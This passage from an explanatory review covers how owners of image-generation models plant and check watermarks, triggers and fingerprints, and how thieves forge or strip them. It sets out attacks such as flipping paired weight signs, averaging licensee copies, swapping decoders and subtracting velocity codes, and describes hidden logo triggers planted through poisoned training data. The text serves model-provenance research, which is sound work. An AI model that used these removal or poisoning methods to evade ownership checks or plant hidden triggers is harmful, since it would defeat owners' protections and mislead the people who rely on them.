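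A judge would also see only pictures of cats. The evidence depends entirely on the private classifier, and when Qi and colleagues replaced it with each of five other models, none detected the signature. In the main experiments, the classifier was a frozen copy of Stable Diffusion v1.4, which anyone can download. An owner would need to use an unpublished model instead, because a thief who guessed the right classifier and class names could run the check and see whether an attempt to remove the signature had worked. Cert-LAS also worked with SDXL and Z-Image as the classifier, so the classifier does not have to share the generator's design.

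## Can a matching signature point to the wrong source?

A signature match can be real and still point to the wrong source. Someone may plant a second signature in a stolen model to pose as its owner. A model may learn a mark from its training images without containing anyone else's weights. When many customers hold copies of one model with the same signature, a match does not show whose copy a service is running. A low false positive rate does not prevent these errors, because none of the matches occurs by chance.

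### False claims of ownership

*Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways to make a false claim of ownership. In ownership piracy, a thief trains a new trigger into the stolen model. In an ambiguity attack, the thief leaves the model unchanged and searches for an input that already gives a suitable output. Other papers often use "ambiguity attack" for both.

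Lee and colleagues studied classifiers, where a false signature is easy to find. A thief can slightly adjust the pixels in a picture of an apple until the classifier labels it "airplane", then present the picture and label as a secret built in from the start. Someone falsely claiming an image generator could try odd prompts until one reliably produced a peculiar picture, then call that picture a signature.

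Planting a new trigger also worked, against all 11 marking methods that Lee and colleagues tested. Neither approach has to remove the genuine signature, so the owner and the thief can each demonstrate a working trigger, and no one can tell from the triggers alone who is lying.

#### Overwriting a logo

Ong and colleagues tested piracy on their GAN logos. They took each marked model and trained a different logo into it by the same method, as a thief might. The quality of the original logo, measured by SSIM, changed as follows:

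| Model | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After training in a second logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| SRGAN | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| CycleGAN | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

After overwriting, all three logos scored well below the 0.75 needed for an unambiguous logo. A thief who overwrites a logo may therefore have the only logo that still works.

Ong and colleagues point out that overwriting also made the models worse. DCGAN's FID rose from 26.5 to 35.7, but the share of pixels in CycleGAN's street scenes that a recognition network classified correctly fell only from 58% to 57%. An owner therefore can't count on the damage to deter a thief.

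#### A name in the signs of the weights

The mark that Ong and colleagues placed in the weights survived overwriting without a single wrong bit. It uses the normalisation layers, which rescale each channel of the network's internal picture. If x̂_i is channel i after normalisation, the layer's output is γ_i · x̂_i + β_i. The owner converts a name into bits, writes each bit as b_i = +1 or −1, and adds this loss during training:

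L_s = Σ max(γ_0 − γ_i · b_i, 0)

The loss is zero when every factor γ_i has the chosen sign and a magnitude of at least the constant γ_0. Each letter takes eight signs, so the test word "EXAMPLE" takes 56 signs. DCGAN has 448 of these factors, enough for 56 letters, and CycleGAN has enough for 656 letters.

If a thief has overwritten the logo, an examiner who obtains the weights can therefore still read the owner's name in them.

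Ong and colleagues also argue that a thief cannot replace the name. When they flipped a random 10% of the signs in DCGAN, its FID rose from 26 to 91. But a thief doesn't have to flip signs at random. Reversing the previous layer's weights for one channel, along with the average that the normalisation layer stores for it, turns x̂_i into −x̂_i. If the thief then reverses γ_i as well, the output is the same as before:

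(−γ_i) · (−x̂_i) + β_i = γ_i · x̂_i + β_i

The model still generates exactly the same images, and the signs of its weights can now encode the thief's name. The mark withstands retraining, but a thief who knows where it is can overwrite it by editing the weights directly.

#### Asking for an unmarked model

Lee and colleagues suggest another way to settle the dispute. A judge could ask both sides for an equally good model without any signature. The real owner can supply the version from before the signature was added, but the thief has never had an unsigned version. A thief who could remove the owner's signature would have used the cleaned model in the first place, and there would be no dispute. Lee and colleagues therefore consider the more serious threat to be a thief who removes the owner's signature and then plants a new one.

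This solution requires the owner to have kept an unmarked version of the model. Ong and colleagues trained their logos in from the start, so their method produces no unmarked version. The solution also does not help an owner who added a signature to a public model such as Stable Diffusion v1.4, because both sides can download the original.

### Recording the secret before release

A dated commitment can settle many of these disputes. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues, 2026) describes how an owner can make one with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length value. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from that value. The owner records the value on a public ledger or with a trusted authority before releasing the model.

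For an image generator, the procedure could look like this:

1. On 10 January, the owner draws a trigger at random and chooses an unpublished picture as the signature. The owner also writes down the test: the prompts, the number of images and the threshold.
2. The owner puts all of this in one file, adds a long random number, and calculates the file's hash with SHA-256, a standard hash function that gives 256 bits.
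3. On 12 January, a timestamping service signs the hash and the date. It never sees the file.
4. On 1 February, the owner releases the model.
5. In September, the owner finds a suspect service, runs the test and gets the picture.
6. The owner gives the file to a neutral expert. The expert calculates its hash, compares it with the January record and repeats the test on the service.

Without the random number, an outsider who suspected that the trigger was "[V]" and the signature was the company's logo could hash likely files until one matched the record.

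A person who discovers an odd response in September has no record of it from January. A thief can plant a second trigger after the release and register it, but its registration date will be later than the owner's.

#### What a commitment does not prove

The record shows that someone knew the trigger and the signature on a certain date, but not that this person trained the model. An employee who copied an unreleased model could plant a trigger and register it before the company registered its own.

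A claimant could also register something that a public model already does. Suppose Stable Diffusion v1.4 gives nearly the same picture every time for some odd prompt. Anyone who registered that prompt and picture today could later claim ownership of every new model that inherited the response. The registration date would be genuine, and the test would succeed. A real owner can counter this suspicion by showing that an earlier version of the model does not respond to the trigger. Including a hash of the marked model's weights in the registered file also helps, because it ties the record to one particular model.

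A claimant could register commitments to a thousand different secrets and reveal only the one that happens to work, so a judge should ask for every commitment the claimant has made for the model.

A commitment does not stop a thief from overwriting the signature. If that happens, the owner still has dated proof of the trigger, but the trigger no longer works.

#### After the trigger becomes known

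Showing the trigger in a dispute exposes it to the operators of other copies, just as a detector would. It also makes false evidence easy to produce, because anyone who knows both the trigger and the signature can train them into an unrelated model. A rival could do this to make an innocent service look guilty, and an accused service could do it to show that a match is not reliable evidence.

Once the trigger becomes public, the signature is weak evidence against any model trained or altered afterward. For older models, the owner should have an expert test all suspect services and save the results before the disclosure.

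Poursiami and colleagues mention that the owner can make the commitment by registering either a separate value for each trigger and its output or a single hash of a secret key that generates all the triggers. With separate values, the owner can reveal one trigger and keep the others for later disputes. Registering the key is simpler, but revealing it exposes every trigger.

### An output that nobody can choose

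Another defence stops the claimant from choosing the signature. *Black-Box Watermark Method Based on Vision Reasoning* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes WaViR, a method for models that turn one picture into another. In WaViR, the trigger picture determines what the signature must look like.

The owner picks a picture A and a secret key K. For each colour, the program cuts the rows of A into blocks P of 32 pixels and calculates

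H = SHA256(P ‖ K)

where ‖ means that the key follows the pixel values. One pixel value takes one byte, and a SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so each hash supplies exactly 32 new pixel values. Together, the hashed blocks form a picture H(A) that looks like random noise. The owner trains the model to return H(A) when it receives A. A claim succeeds if the SSIM between the model's output and H(A) is at least 0.9.

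Without this rule, a false claimant can work backwards from an output to an input that produces it. The rule requires the output to also be the hash picture of that same input. Any change to the input changes the required output unpredictably, so the claimant can't gradually adjust the input towards a match.

Liu and colleagues tested WaViR on MPRNet, which removes rain from photographs, and on a CycleGAN that turns photographs into Monet-style paintings and back. The owner's picture scored 0.998 on MPRNet and 0.959 on CycleGAN, while pictures the researchers reverse-engineered scored 0.004 and 0.111. None of 100 ordinary pictures reached 0.9.

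To make the signature last, training alternates between planting it and using ordinary pictures alone, which simulates later fine-tuning. After actual fine-tuning, the scores were 0.914 and 0.911, just above the threshold. Without the simulated fine-tuning, they were 0.767 and 0.850, so the owner's claim would have failed.

The loss of image quality was considerable for MPRNet, though Liu and colleagues describe the loss as minor. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of pixel error, fell from 34.7 to 31.4 decibels, which means the average squared error more than doubled.

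WaViR also doesn't stop piracy, because a thief who has the weights can choose a new picture and key, calculate the hash picture and train the model to return it. The forgery test covered only reverse-engineered pictures, not this attack. An owner would still need a dated commitment to show whose signature came first.

The same idea could work for text-to-image models, with a hash of the trigger determining the signature, but only if the signature is long enough. Suppose an owner calculated SleeperMark's 48-bit message from the trigger and a key. A false claimant could decode a string of bits from a model's images and try different keys until the hash matched it in 41 places. Each try has about a three in ten million chance of succeeding, so roughly three million tries would be enough, which takes a computer seconds. A picture made of hashes contains far too many values for this attack to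 work.

### Marks that come from the training data

A model can also display someone's mark because it learned from marked pictures. In *Silent Branding Attack* (CVPR 2025), Jang, Choi and colleagues put logos into training pictures without mentioning them in the captions. Models trained on those pictures drew the logos unprompted.

The researchers began by fine-tuning SDXL on pictures of a toy in many different places and styles, with captions that never mentioned the toy. The toy then appeared in every image they show for ordinary prompts such as "a cozy campfire scene". If something appears throughout the training pictures but not in the captions, the model learns to draw it whatever the prompt.

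To hide a logo in existing pictures, a program first teaches SDXL what the logo looks like. It then makes small edits to each picture until the logo emerges somewhere natural, such as on a backpack, and redraws only that area in the style of the picture. Jang and colleagues used eight invented logos and fine-tuned SDXL on two collections, one of general pictures and one of tarot cards:

| Share of training pictures with the logo | Generated images with the logo, general pictures | Generated images with the logo, tarot cards |
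|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% |

The method doesn't depend on the type of model. When all the training pictures carried the logo, it appeared in 23.9% and 33.9% of the images from a FLUX model.

Logos can also spread from one model to another through generated images. Jang and colleagues trained a second model on images from a model that had learned a logo, without copying the first model's weights. In four trials, the logo appeared in 51%, 48%, 43% and 18% of the first model's images, and in 43%, 41%, 35% and 7% of the second's. An owner who marks every output should therefore expect the mark to appear in unrelated models once others have trained on enough of the published images.

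Training data can even create a trigger. Jang and colleagues added "4K, high quality" to the captions of pictures with the logo, which made up 5% of the collection. The logo then appeared in 45.5% of images when the prompt contained those words. A triggered signature can therefore spread to someone else's model through training if triggered images are published with their prompts, which an owner might do by posting test results online.

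#### Marking a dataset on purpose

Jang and colleagues suggest that artists could use the method to protect their own pictures. Other researchers have designed faint marks for this purpose and call them radioactive because the marks pass from the training pictures to the model's output.

One such mark is HMARK, by Li, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *HMARK*. A diffusion model processes each picture and adds a small offset Δ at the narrowest point of its U-Net, where the numbers mostly describe content and not individual pixels. This can make a face look slightly older or change its makeup a little. The effect on a picture x is approximately

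x_marked ≈ x + B(x) · Δ

where B(x) describes how a change at that point alters the pixels. B(x) differs from picture to picture, but Δ is the same for all pictures with the same message. The marks therefore don't cancel out across the collection, and the average picture shifts by about E[B(x)] · Δ. A model that learns what the collection looks like learns this shift too.

The team marked 10,000 pictures with an 8-bit message and used LoRA to fine-tune a model that draws celebrity faces. A detector distinguished the resulting images from unmarked ones with 98.6% accuracy and read 95.1% of the bits correctly. Eight bits allow only 256 messages, too few to distinguish many data owners.

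A 2026 benchmark, *Evaluating Dataset Watermarking for Fine-tuning Traceability of Customized Diffusion Models*, tested four other dataset watermarks. On SDXL, tracing accuracy ranged from 88.7% to 98.4% for celebrity faces and Pokémon drawings, and from 70.2% to 83.4% for paintings, depending on how the researchers fine-tuned the model. After they applied their own removal method, accuracy fell to between 49% and 59%, close to guessing. A missing watermark therefore does not prove that a model wasn't fine-tuned on the marked pictures.

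#### Recognising an artist's style

Pictures that are already online without a mark need a different approach. Chen, Wang and Lu, in *StyleSentinel*, published in 2026, treat the artist's style itself as a fingerprint. Their program works in three stages:

1. It generates extra examples for training. One model describes each of the artist's pictures in words, and another draws a new picture from the description in the same style.
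2. An image-recognition network extracts features at three levels, from brushstrokes to overall composition. The program learns how much weight to give each level and combines them into one list of numbers.
3. It learns a centre point and a radius that enclose the artist's pictures and leave other pictures outside. A suspect image matches the style if it falls within the radius.

With a false positive rate of 1% per image, StyleSentinel recognised 92.5% to 95.3% of imitations of artists from WikiArt, a large collection of paintings. It did about as well on two commercial services that let customers train a model on their own pictures.

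But a match does not show that the model was trained on particular pictures. When a suspect model had learned from entirely different works by the same artist, StyleSentinel still recognised 79% to 86% of its images. This helps artists who cannot know which of their works an imitator has copied, but a model trained only on works the artist had licensed, or on someone else's skilful imitations, could also match. The false positive rate was measured on images in unrelated styles, so it does not show how often the test would wrongly match work by a follower of the same school.

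#### Copied data or copied weights?

The different kinds of match support different accusations. What an owner should expect to find depends on how the suspect model came about:

| What the owner looks for | The suspect copied the owner's model | The suspect trained on the model's ordinary images | The suspect trained on the owner's own pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered signature, never published | Yes | No | No |
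| Mark on every image from the model | Yes | Often | No |
| Mark on the owner's own pictures | If the model learned it | Possibly | Often |
| Similar style | Yes | Often | Often |

Only the secret triggered signature distinguishes copied weights from copied data. If an owner also marks every image, a suspect service's images may carry that general mark even though the trigger does nothing. In that case, the operator may have trained on the owner's images, or may have copied the model and removed or blocked the triggered signature.

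Training on the images could still break the terms under which the owner supplied them, but that is a different claim from saying the model was copied, and it needs different evidence.

### Which copy did it come from?

Even a signature that comes from the weights identifies a family of models, not a specific model within it. Suppose a company licenses its model to 50 firms, and every copy has the same signature. If that signature appears on an unknown website, any of the 50 firms could have leaked the model, or the website could be a legitimate customer of one of them.

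The owner has to give each licensed copy its own signature to tell the copies apart. The owner could use a separate trigger for each copy, but would then have to try every trigger on each suspect service, and the service's operator would probably notice. Using the same trigger with a different hidden message in each copy avoids this, though SleeperMark needs retraining for every new message.

Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, describe a method that needs no retraining and no trigger. Every image carries a 48-bit serial number, which the paper calls a fingerprint. The owner inserts a small module into the image decoder, with a normalisation step between two convolutions, layers that combine the channels of the internal picture:

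F_out = Conv_2( γ · Conv_1(F_in) + β )

F_in and F_out are the internal picture before and after the module. Two small networks calculate γ and β from the serial number. During training, the program draws a new serial number at every step, so the system learns to handle any number. To produce another copy later, the owner only has to calculate a new γ and β.

On Stable Diffusion v2, the method raised the FID from 23.3 to 24.0, and a decoder read 99.6% of the bits correctly. The team also created 10,000 copies of the model and generated ten images with each. When at least 41 bits had to match, the method traced nearly every image to the right copy.

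A longer list of licensees makes false accusations more likely. An unrelated image reaches 41 matches with a given serial number about three times in ten million. If the owner compares such an image with 10,000 serial numbers, the chance that at least one will match is about 0.3%. The owner can reduce this chance by checking several images or using longer numbers.

The serial number is in the image decoder, which is easy to swap. Fei and colleagues found that bypassing or resetting the added module ruined the pictures, but a thief could replace the whole decoder with a standard one. Stable Diffusion's public decoder should still work, because the method leaves the denoiser and the image encoder unchanged.

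#### When licensees combine their copies

Two licensees who merge their copies dilute both serial numbers, even if they know nothing about how the marks work. Fei and colleagues averaged the weights of two copies for several methods and measured detection with a false positive rate of one in 10,000:

| Method | FID of the combined model | Bits that match each licensee | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
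| Stable Signature | 23.8 | about 75% | 41% |
| AquaLoRA | 27.8 | about 71% | 45% |
| The new method, without protection | 23.6 | about 75% | 47% |
| The new method, with protection | 79.5 | about 76% | 47% |

About half of the bits in two random serial numbers are the same, and those bits survive averaging. Where the numbers differ, the decoder has to guess and matches each licensee half the time, which adds another 25% and brings the total to 75%.

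The owner therefore has to choose between missing guilty licensees and implicating innocent ones. If each of the 48 bits matched independently with a 75% chance, a guilty licensee would reach 41 matches in only about 6% of images. The looser threshold in the table would catch each guilty licensee in nearly half of the images. But its false positive rate of one in 10,000 applies to each comparison, so with 10,000 licensees, about one innocent licensee would match each image by chance. Fei and colleagues also warn that a combined model can point to someone who had no part in making it.

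Their protection makes the combined model useless instead of trying to identify who combined it. Before giving each licensee a copy, the owner reorders the module's channels, rescales their weights and flips some of the signs, differently for each copy. The changes cancel out within a copy, much like the paired sign changes that would let a thief rewrite the name in a GAN, but not when copies are averaged. If one copy multiplies a value by 2 and then by 3, and another multiplies it by −2 and then by −3, both multiply it by 6. Averaging the factors gives 0 and 0, so the averaged model multiplies the value by 0. In the test, the FID rose to 79.5, which indicates badly damaged pictures.

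The protection covers only the added module. Two licensees could average the rest of their models and use one licensee's decoder unchanged. The pictures should still look good, but they would carry that licensee's serial number. If the licensees installed a standard decoder instead, the pictures would not carry that number.

Older work on copied films and pictures used serial numbers designed so that when a few people mix their copies, the result still points to at least one of them. Fei and colleagues object that these numbers may need more bits than current marks on models can hold, and that they help only after someone has made the combined copy.

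Even a perfect match with one licensee's serial number identifies only the copy, not who leaked it. An employee may have sold it, or an intruder may have taken it from the licensee's servers, and the serial number would be the same in either case.

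## Can a model's source be checked without planting a trigger?

An owner has to plant a signature before releasing a model, because it can't be added to copies already in circulation. Planting one also changes the model. Other researchers instead look for a fingerprint, a trait that the model already has and that models derived from it inherit.

### What a model draws when the prompt leaves it open

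*Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) reports that a small network can tell 25 sources of images apart from single pictures, with 98.9% accuracy. Fine-tuning can change a model's colours and style, however, and hide such traces. Lee, Koo and Kwak (2026), in *CSF*, therefore compare what models draw rather than how the pictures look. A prompt for "a dangerous animal" does not say which animal, and one model may favour wolves where another favours tigers. The test works as follows:

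1. The owner writes 42 prompts, each with a broad category (animal, bird, flower, fruit or baked good), an adjective and a setting, such as a dangerous animal in a dimmed studio.
2. The suspect model generates 30 images per prompt, or 1,260 in total. At four cents an image, this costs about $50. The owner does the same with each base model that the suspect might descend from.
3. CLIP, the model that matches images with text, gives each image a list of probabilities, for example 70% wolf and 20% fox.
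4. For each prompt, the program compares the suspect's 30 lists with those of every base model. The closest base model gets that prompt's vote.

The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance. For two sets of 30 lists, p and q, it pairs each list in one set with a list in the other so that the total difference is as small as possible:

W = min √( (1/30) Σ ‖p_i − q_π(i)‖² ), over all pairings π

If a base model gets s of T votes, the estimate of its true share is (s + 1)/(T + 2). Lee and colleagues accept a match only if the 95% interval around this estimate lies entirely above one half.

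The test covered 13 derivatives of six base models: FLUX.1 dev, Kandinsky 2.2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. All 13 passed, and seven scored 0.977, or 42 votes out of 42. SDXL-Lightning, a distilled model that draws an image in four steps, scored 0.864. DreamShaper, a merger of fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 models, had the lowest score at 0.659, or 28 votes, and its interval began at 0.515.

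Lee and colleagues argue that the fingerprint lasts because fine-tuning data rarely contain such combinations of words, just as they rarely contain a planted trigger. Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because WatermarkDM's trigger is at least as rare and its QR code still disappears. Perhaps a general tendency to draw certain animals is harder to remove than one memorised picture. The results on real derivatives are better evidence that the fingerprint lasts than this argument is.

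People can see the fingerprint too. In an online study, 50 participants looked at images from a fine-tuned model and tried to pick its base model. They were right 71% of the time with CSF's prompts and 18% of the time with ordinary ones. *CSF* describes three choices per question but its supplement describes four, so guessing would be right either 33% or 25% of the time.

#### When the true source is not on the list

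Every suspect in this experiment came from one of the six candidate families, but a real suspect might come from none of them. The program would still give each vote to the closest candidate, which could produce a false match. Based on the distances in the supplement, if FLUX had not been on the list, Stable Diffusion 3 would have been the closest candidate on average for both FLUX derivatives. It is unknown whether that model would have won enough votes for a match.

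The votes are also less independent than the formula assumes. For example, nine of the prompts ask for fruit, so a tendency to draw apples could decide several votes at once. The true interval is therefore probably wider, which matters for models that only just passed, such as DreamShaper.

Closely related models are even harder to separate. Stable Diffusion v1.4 is closer to v1.5 (average distance 0.33) than DreamShaper is (0.50). This is not an error by CSF's standard, because v1.4 and v1.5 are one family under CSF. But a company whose product is built on v1.5 could not use CSF to tell copies of its product from the many other models built on v1.5.

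Ha, Ding and colleagues, in *Identifying Provenance of Generative Text-to-Image Models*, deal with the incomplete list more directly. They use detailed prompts and compare the visual features of the images with those from a pool of base models. They test whether the suspect is a fine-tuned model before naming a likely parent.

#### Prompts that always give the same picture

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation*, search for ordinary prompts that make a model draw nearly the same picture from any starting noise. The prompts come from training captions on which the model had an unusually low loss. The repeated picture resembles a triggered signature, though nobody planted it, and a judge could check it by eye. They report that these prompts distinguish independently trained models and still work after fine-tuning. An owner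 would have to try each prompt on other models first, because several models may have memorised the same widely copied picture.

Another method is better suited to checking whether a service runs exactly the model it advertises. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization*, look for prompts on the border between two concepts. When they blended the encoded prompts for a corgi and a bagel, Stable Diffusion v2.1 gave mixed results at between 35% and 65% bagel, and a model called Dreamlike Photoreal did so at between 60% and 75%. A prompt near one model's border gives mixed results on that model and consistent results on others. Fine-tuning might move the border, so a changed result would not rule out that the service's model was derived from the advertised one.

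### A noise that only one model turns into the right picture

Some samplers add no fresh noise during generation, so the starting noise fully determines the image. Different models turn the same noise into different images. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Copyright Protection via Intrinsic Model Fingerprinting*, use this in a method called TrajPrint:

1. The owner hides a 48-bit message in an ordinary picture with a separate encoder.
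2. The program runs the owner's model backwards from that picture to a starting noise x_T.
3. Running a model backwards is inexact, and the small errors destroy the message. The program therefore adjusts the noise in 200 rounds until the model draws a picture with a readable message.
4. The owner gives the finished noise z to the suspect model and decodes the message from its picture.

The adjustment minimises

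L(z) = L_w(z) + 0.6 · L_rec(z) + 0.05 · ‖z − x_T‖²

L_w penalises wrong bits, L_rec penalises visible differences from the original picture, and the last term keeps the noise close to x_T. The method does not change the model's weights.

Chen and colleagues made 20 such noises for each of five models, including Stable Diffusion v1.5, v2.1 and XL. The right model returned 97.8% to 99.8% of the bits correctly, and the wrong ones 52.5% to 59.4%. The figure for the wrong models rose to between 66% and 77% when the program began from random noise instead of x_T, because the adjusted noise had become a pattern that many models turn into the message.

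The decision rule has a weakness. It tests whether the average share of correct bits, b̄, is above 50%:

t = (b̄ − 0.5) / (s/√N)

where s is the standard deviation and N the number of pictures. All 20 pairings of a noise with the wrong model averaged slightly above 50%, so with enough pictures the test would flag unrelated models. For a noise made for v1.5 and given to v2.1, the p-value was 0.032 with 20 pictures. With 80 pictures and the same average and spread, it would fall below 0.001, the level that the team treats as a match. A minimum share of correct bits, such as the 41 out of 48 used for SleeperMark, would avoid this.

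After fine-tuning with LoRA or DreamBooth, at least 91.6% of the bits were still correct, enough to pass that stricter rule. Heavier pruning, which removes some of a model's weights, lowered the share to 70.5% for one model, PixArt-α, too low to pass.

TrajPrint is of little use against an ordinary website because the tester must supply the starting noise, which programs such as ComfyUI allow but most prompt boxes do not. Its accuracy also dropped markedly with a sampler that adds fresh noise. An earlier method, in *Fingerprinting Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, requires the tester to supply noise at every step and produces a QR code that anyone can scan. A key made for Stable Diffusion v1.4 also produced the code on v1.5 and on three community models. The paper counts these matches as successes because it considers the models derivatives, but they are further evidence that such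 a test may identify a family of models rather than a specific model.

### Does the suspect reconstruct the owner's training images too well?

Diffusion models usually remove noise more accurately from images they trained on than from new ones. Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Membership is Ownership*, use this difference in a test called MiO. The owner keeps some of the training images private as evidence. For a model trained on the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10, the owner keeps 5,000.

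The program adds noise to an evidence image x at 50 random levels. Each time, the suspect model estimates the clean image x̂_0 in a single step, and the program calculates the error per value:

e_t(x) = ‖x − x̂_0‖² / (number of values in x)

The image's score s(x) is the 25th percentile of the 50 errors. Plain skies are easier to reconstruct than crowds, so a low score alone proves little. A group of 50 helper networks, trained on images that the owner's model never saw, predicts the average μ(x) and spread σ(x) that the score of an unseen image like x would have. The image counts as recognised if

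log(1 + s(x)) ≤ μ(x) + σ(x) · Φ⁻¹(α)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With α = 0.001, one unseen image in a thousand should pass by chance.

An unrelated model should therefore recognise about five of 5,000 evidence images. The test requires 20, a result that chance would produce less than once in a million times. The owner's CIFAR-10 model recognised about 75% of its training images, so a copy should recognise many times more than 20.

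The test assumes that an unrelated model recognises only one in a thousand unseen images. If it recognised 1% of them, it would pass the test almost every time. This could happen if the suspect were better than the owner's model at removing noise from every image. The tester could check for this by running the same count on similar images outside the training set, since a copy should recognise far fewer of those.

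MiO also requires the owner's model to reconstruct the evidence images clearly better than public reference models do. The ratio of the average difference to its standard deviation must be more than 2. It was between 16 and 87 for small models trained from scratch, but only between 2.36 and 2.65 for Stable Diffusion v1.4 fine-tuned on 1,000 photographs and compared with other models of the same family. MiO can therefore distinguish an owner's version from the public model it was built on, but only by a small margin.

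The CIFAR-10 model still recognised about 75% of its training images after 500 further training steps, and adding moderate random noise to its weights also had little effect on that share. Distillation defeated the test, because a new model that Jiang and colleagues trained from scratch on 50,000 images generated by the owner's model recognised none of the evidence images at α = 0.001.

Like a dataset mark, MiO shows that a model had contact with the data, which is less than the method's name implies. It does not by itself prove that anyone copied the weights, because a firm that had licensed the same photographs and trained its own model on them might also pass the test. The tester also needs full access to the suspect model, and the owner has to show private training images to a court or an expert.

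### A planted code that leaves the picture almost unchanged

Wang (2026), in *Dynamics-Level Watermarking of Flow Matching Models with Random Codes*, keeps the idea of a planted mark but moves it out of the picture. At each moment t, from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished image), a flow-matching model estimates a velocity, the direction and speed at which the noisy image x should change. Training adds a small secret push to the original velocity u:

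v(x, t) = u(x, t) + a · sin(2πt) · P c_m

The code c_m has one entry for each bit of the message, positive for 1 and negative for 0. The secret matrix P spreads these entries over the whole image, and a sets the strength. The sine is positive in the first half of generation and negative in the second, so the model pushes the image one way and then back, and the two pushes largely cancel before the image is finished.

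To read the message, the tester sends the model N noisy images x_i with times t_i and averages its estimates:

ŝ = (1/N) Σ sin(2πt_i) · Pᵀ v(x_i, t_i)

Multiplying by the same sine and secret matrix makes the code stand out from the rest of the velocity, and the sign of each entry gives one bit. Wang recovered every 32-bit message tested on five image generators, including one based on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The marked models' FIDs were between 0.992 and 1.041 times those of the unmarked models.

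The code survived pruning of 25% of the weights and rounding of the weights to four bits, but fine-tuning did more damage. After 1,000 steps on clean data, no 32-bit message was recovered in full, and 71.3% of the bits were correct. An unmarked model would get at least that many right, about 23 out of 32, by chance about 1% of the time.

A thief can also remove the code without knowing the key. The sine is public, so the thief can estimate the part of the velocity that follows it and subtract that part. This reduced the share of correct bits to 48%, no better than guessing, and barely changed the FID. Wang therefore recommends the method only for audits where nobody is trying to defeat the check.

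The velocity code has one advantage over a trigger. In a direct comparison on CIFAR-10, Wang trained new models to imitate the velocities of marked ones. The new models reproduced the whole code but none of the triggered mark. However, few commercial services let customers see velocities, so thieves and owners will rarely be able to use them.

### How do these checks compare with a trigger?

| Check | What the tester needs | Can it start after release? | After fine-tuning | Closely related models | Can a lay person see the result? |
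|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered picture (WatermarkDM) | Prompts only | No | Usually lost within 2,000 steps | Match unlikely unless they inherited the mark | Yes |
| Triggered hidden message (SleeperMark) | Prompts and a private decoder | No | In at least 93% of triggered images in the main tests | Match unlikely unless they inherited the mark | No |
| CSF | Prompts and a list of base models | Yes | All 13 derivatives matched | Identifies the family only | Partly, 71% correct in a study |
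| TrajPrint | Control of the starting noise | Yes | At least 91.6% of bits correct | v1.5 and v2.1 separated, closer relatives untested | Yes, the picture reappears |
| MiO | The suspect's weights and private training images | Yes, if the owner kept such images | Little change after 500 steps | Separated by a small margin | No |
| Velocity code | The model's velocity estimates | No | 32-bit message incomplete after 1,000 steps | Match unlikely unless they inherited the mark | No |

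The durability figures come from different models, training runs and measures, so they do not rank the methods.

Lee and colleagues argue that planted marks lower a model's quality and that a thief who learns about one can remove it. The quality argument is weak for the best designs, since SleeperMark hardly raised the FID. Removal is a more serious problem, because the first test can expose the trigger and a direct attack can erase even SleeperMark's message. CSF has no fixed secret to find, because the owner can write new prompts after the theft. After Lee and colleagues used a concept-erasure method to remove animals from a copy of Stable Diffusion v1.5, CSF still identified the right model family from prompts about animals.

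Determined thieves may still find fingerprints easier to defeat than these results suggest, because most suspects in the CSF and TrajPrint tests were fine-tuned or compressed models whose makers had no reason to evade a check. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks designed for the weak points of ten language-model fingerprinting schemes. The attacks got past all ten while keeping the models useful. In language-model research, "fingerprint" includes planted marks, so the result weakens the case for methods that plant a trigger as well as those that don't.

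An operator may be able to interfere with these checks without altering the model. A service that expands short prompts could turn "a dangerous animal" into a detailed description of a wolf, and CSF would measure the tendencies of the prompt-rewriting program instead of the image model's. A sampler that adds fresh noise would interfere with TrajPrint. Cert-LAS also avoids an odd-looking trigger, but it still has to be planted.

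The two kinds of evidence also differ in what they prove. If an owner plants a random 48-bit message, they can calculate exactly the chance that an unrelated model matches it. For CSF, that chance depends on which base models are on the list. Anyone with a copy of a model can also work out its CSF profile or a TrajPrint noise for it. A match therefore links the suspect model to a particular model or family, and the owner has to show separately who made that model. Huang and colleagues suggest depositing the fingerprint with a trusted third party before release, but then the owner can't wait until after release to start.

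An owner can use both a signature and a fingerprint for a new model, but only a fingerprint for a model already released without a signature. CSF's prompts look fairly ordinary and contain no secret, so the owner of a new model can use them to find services that probably run a model from the right family, then try the trigger only on those.
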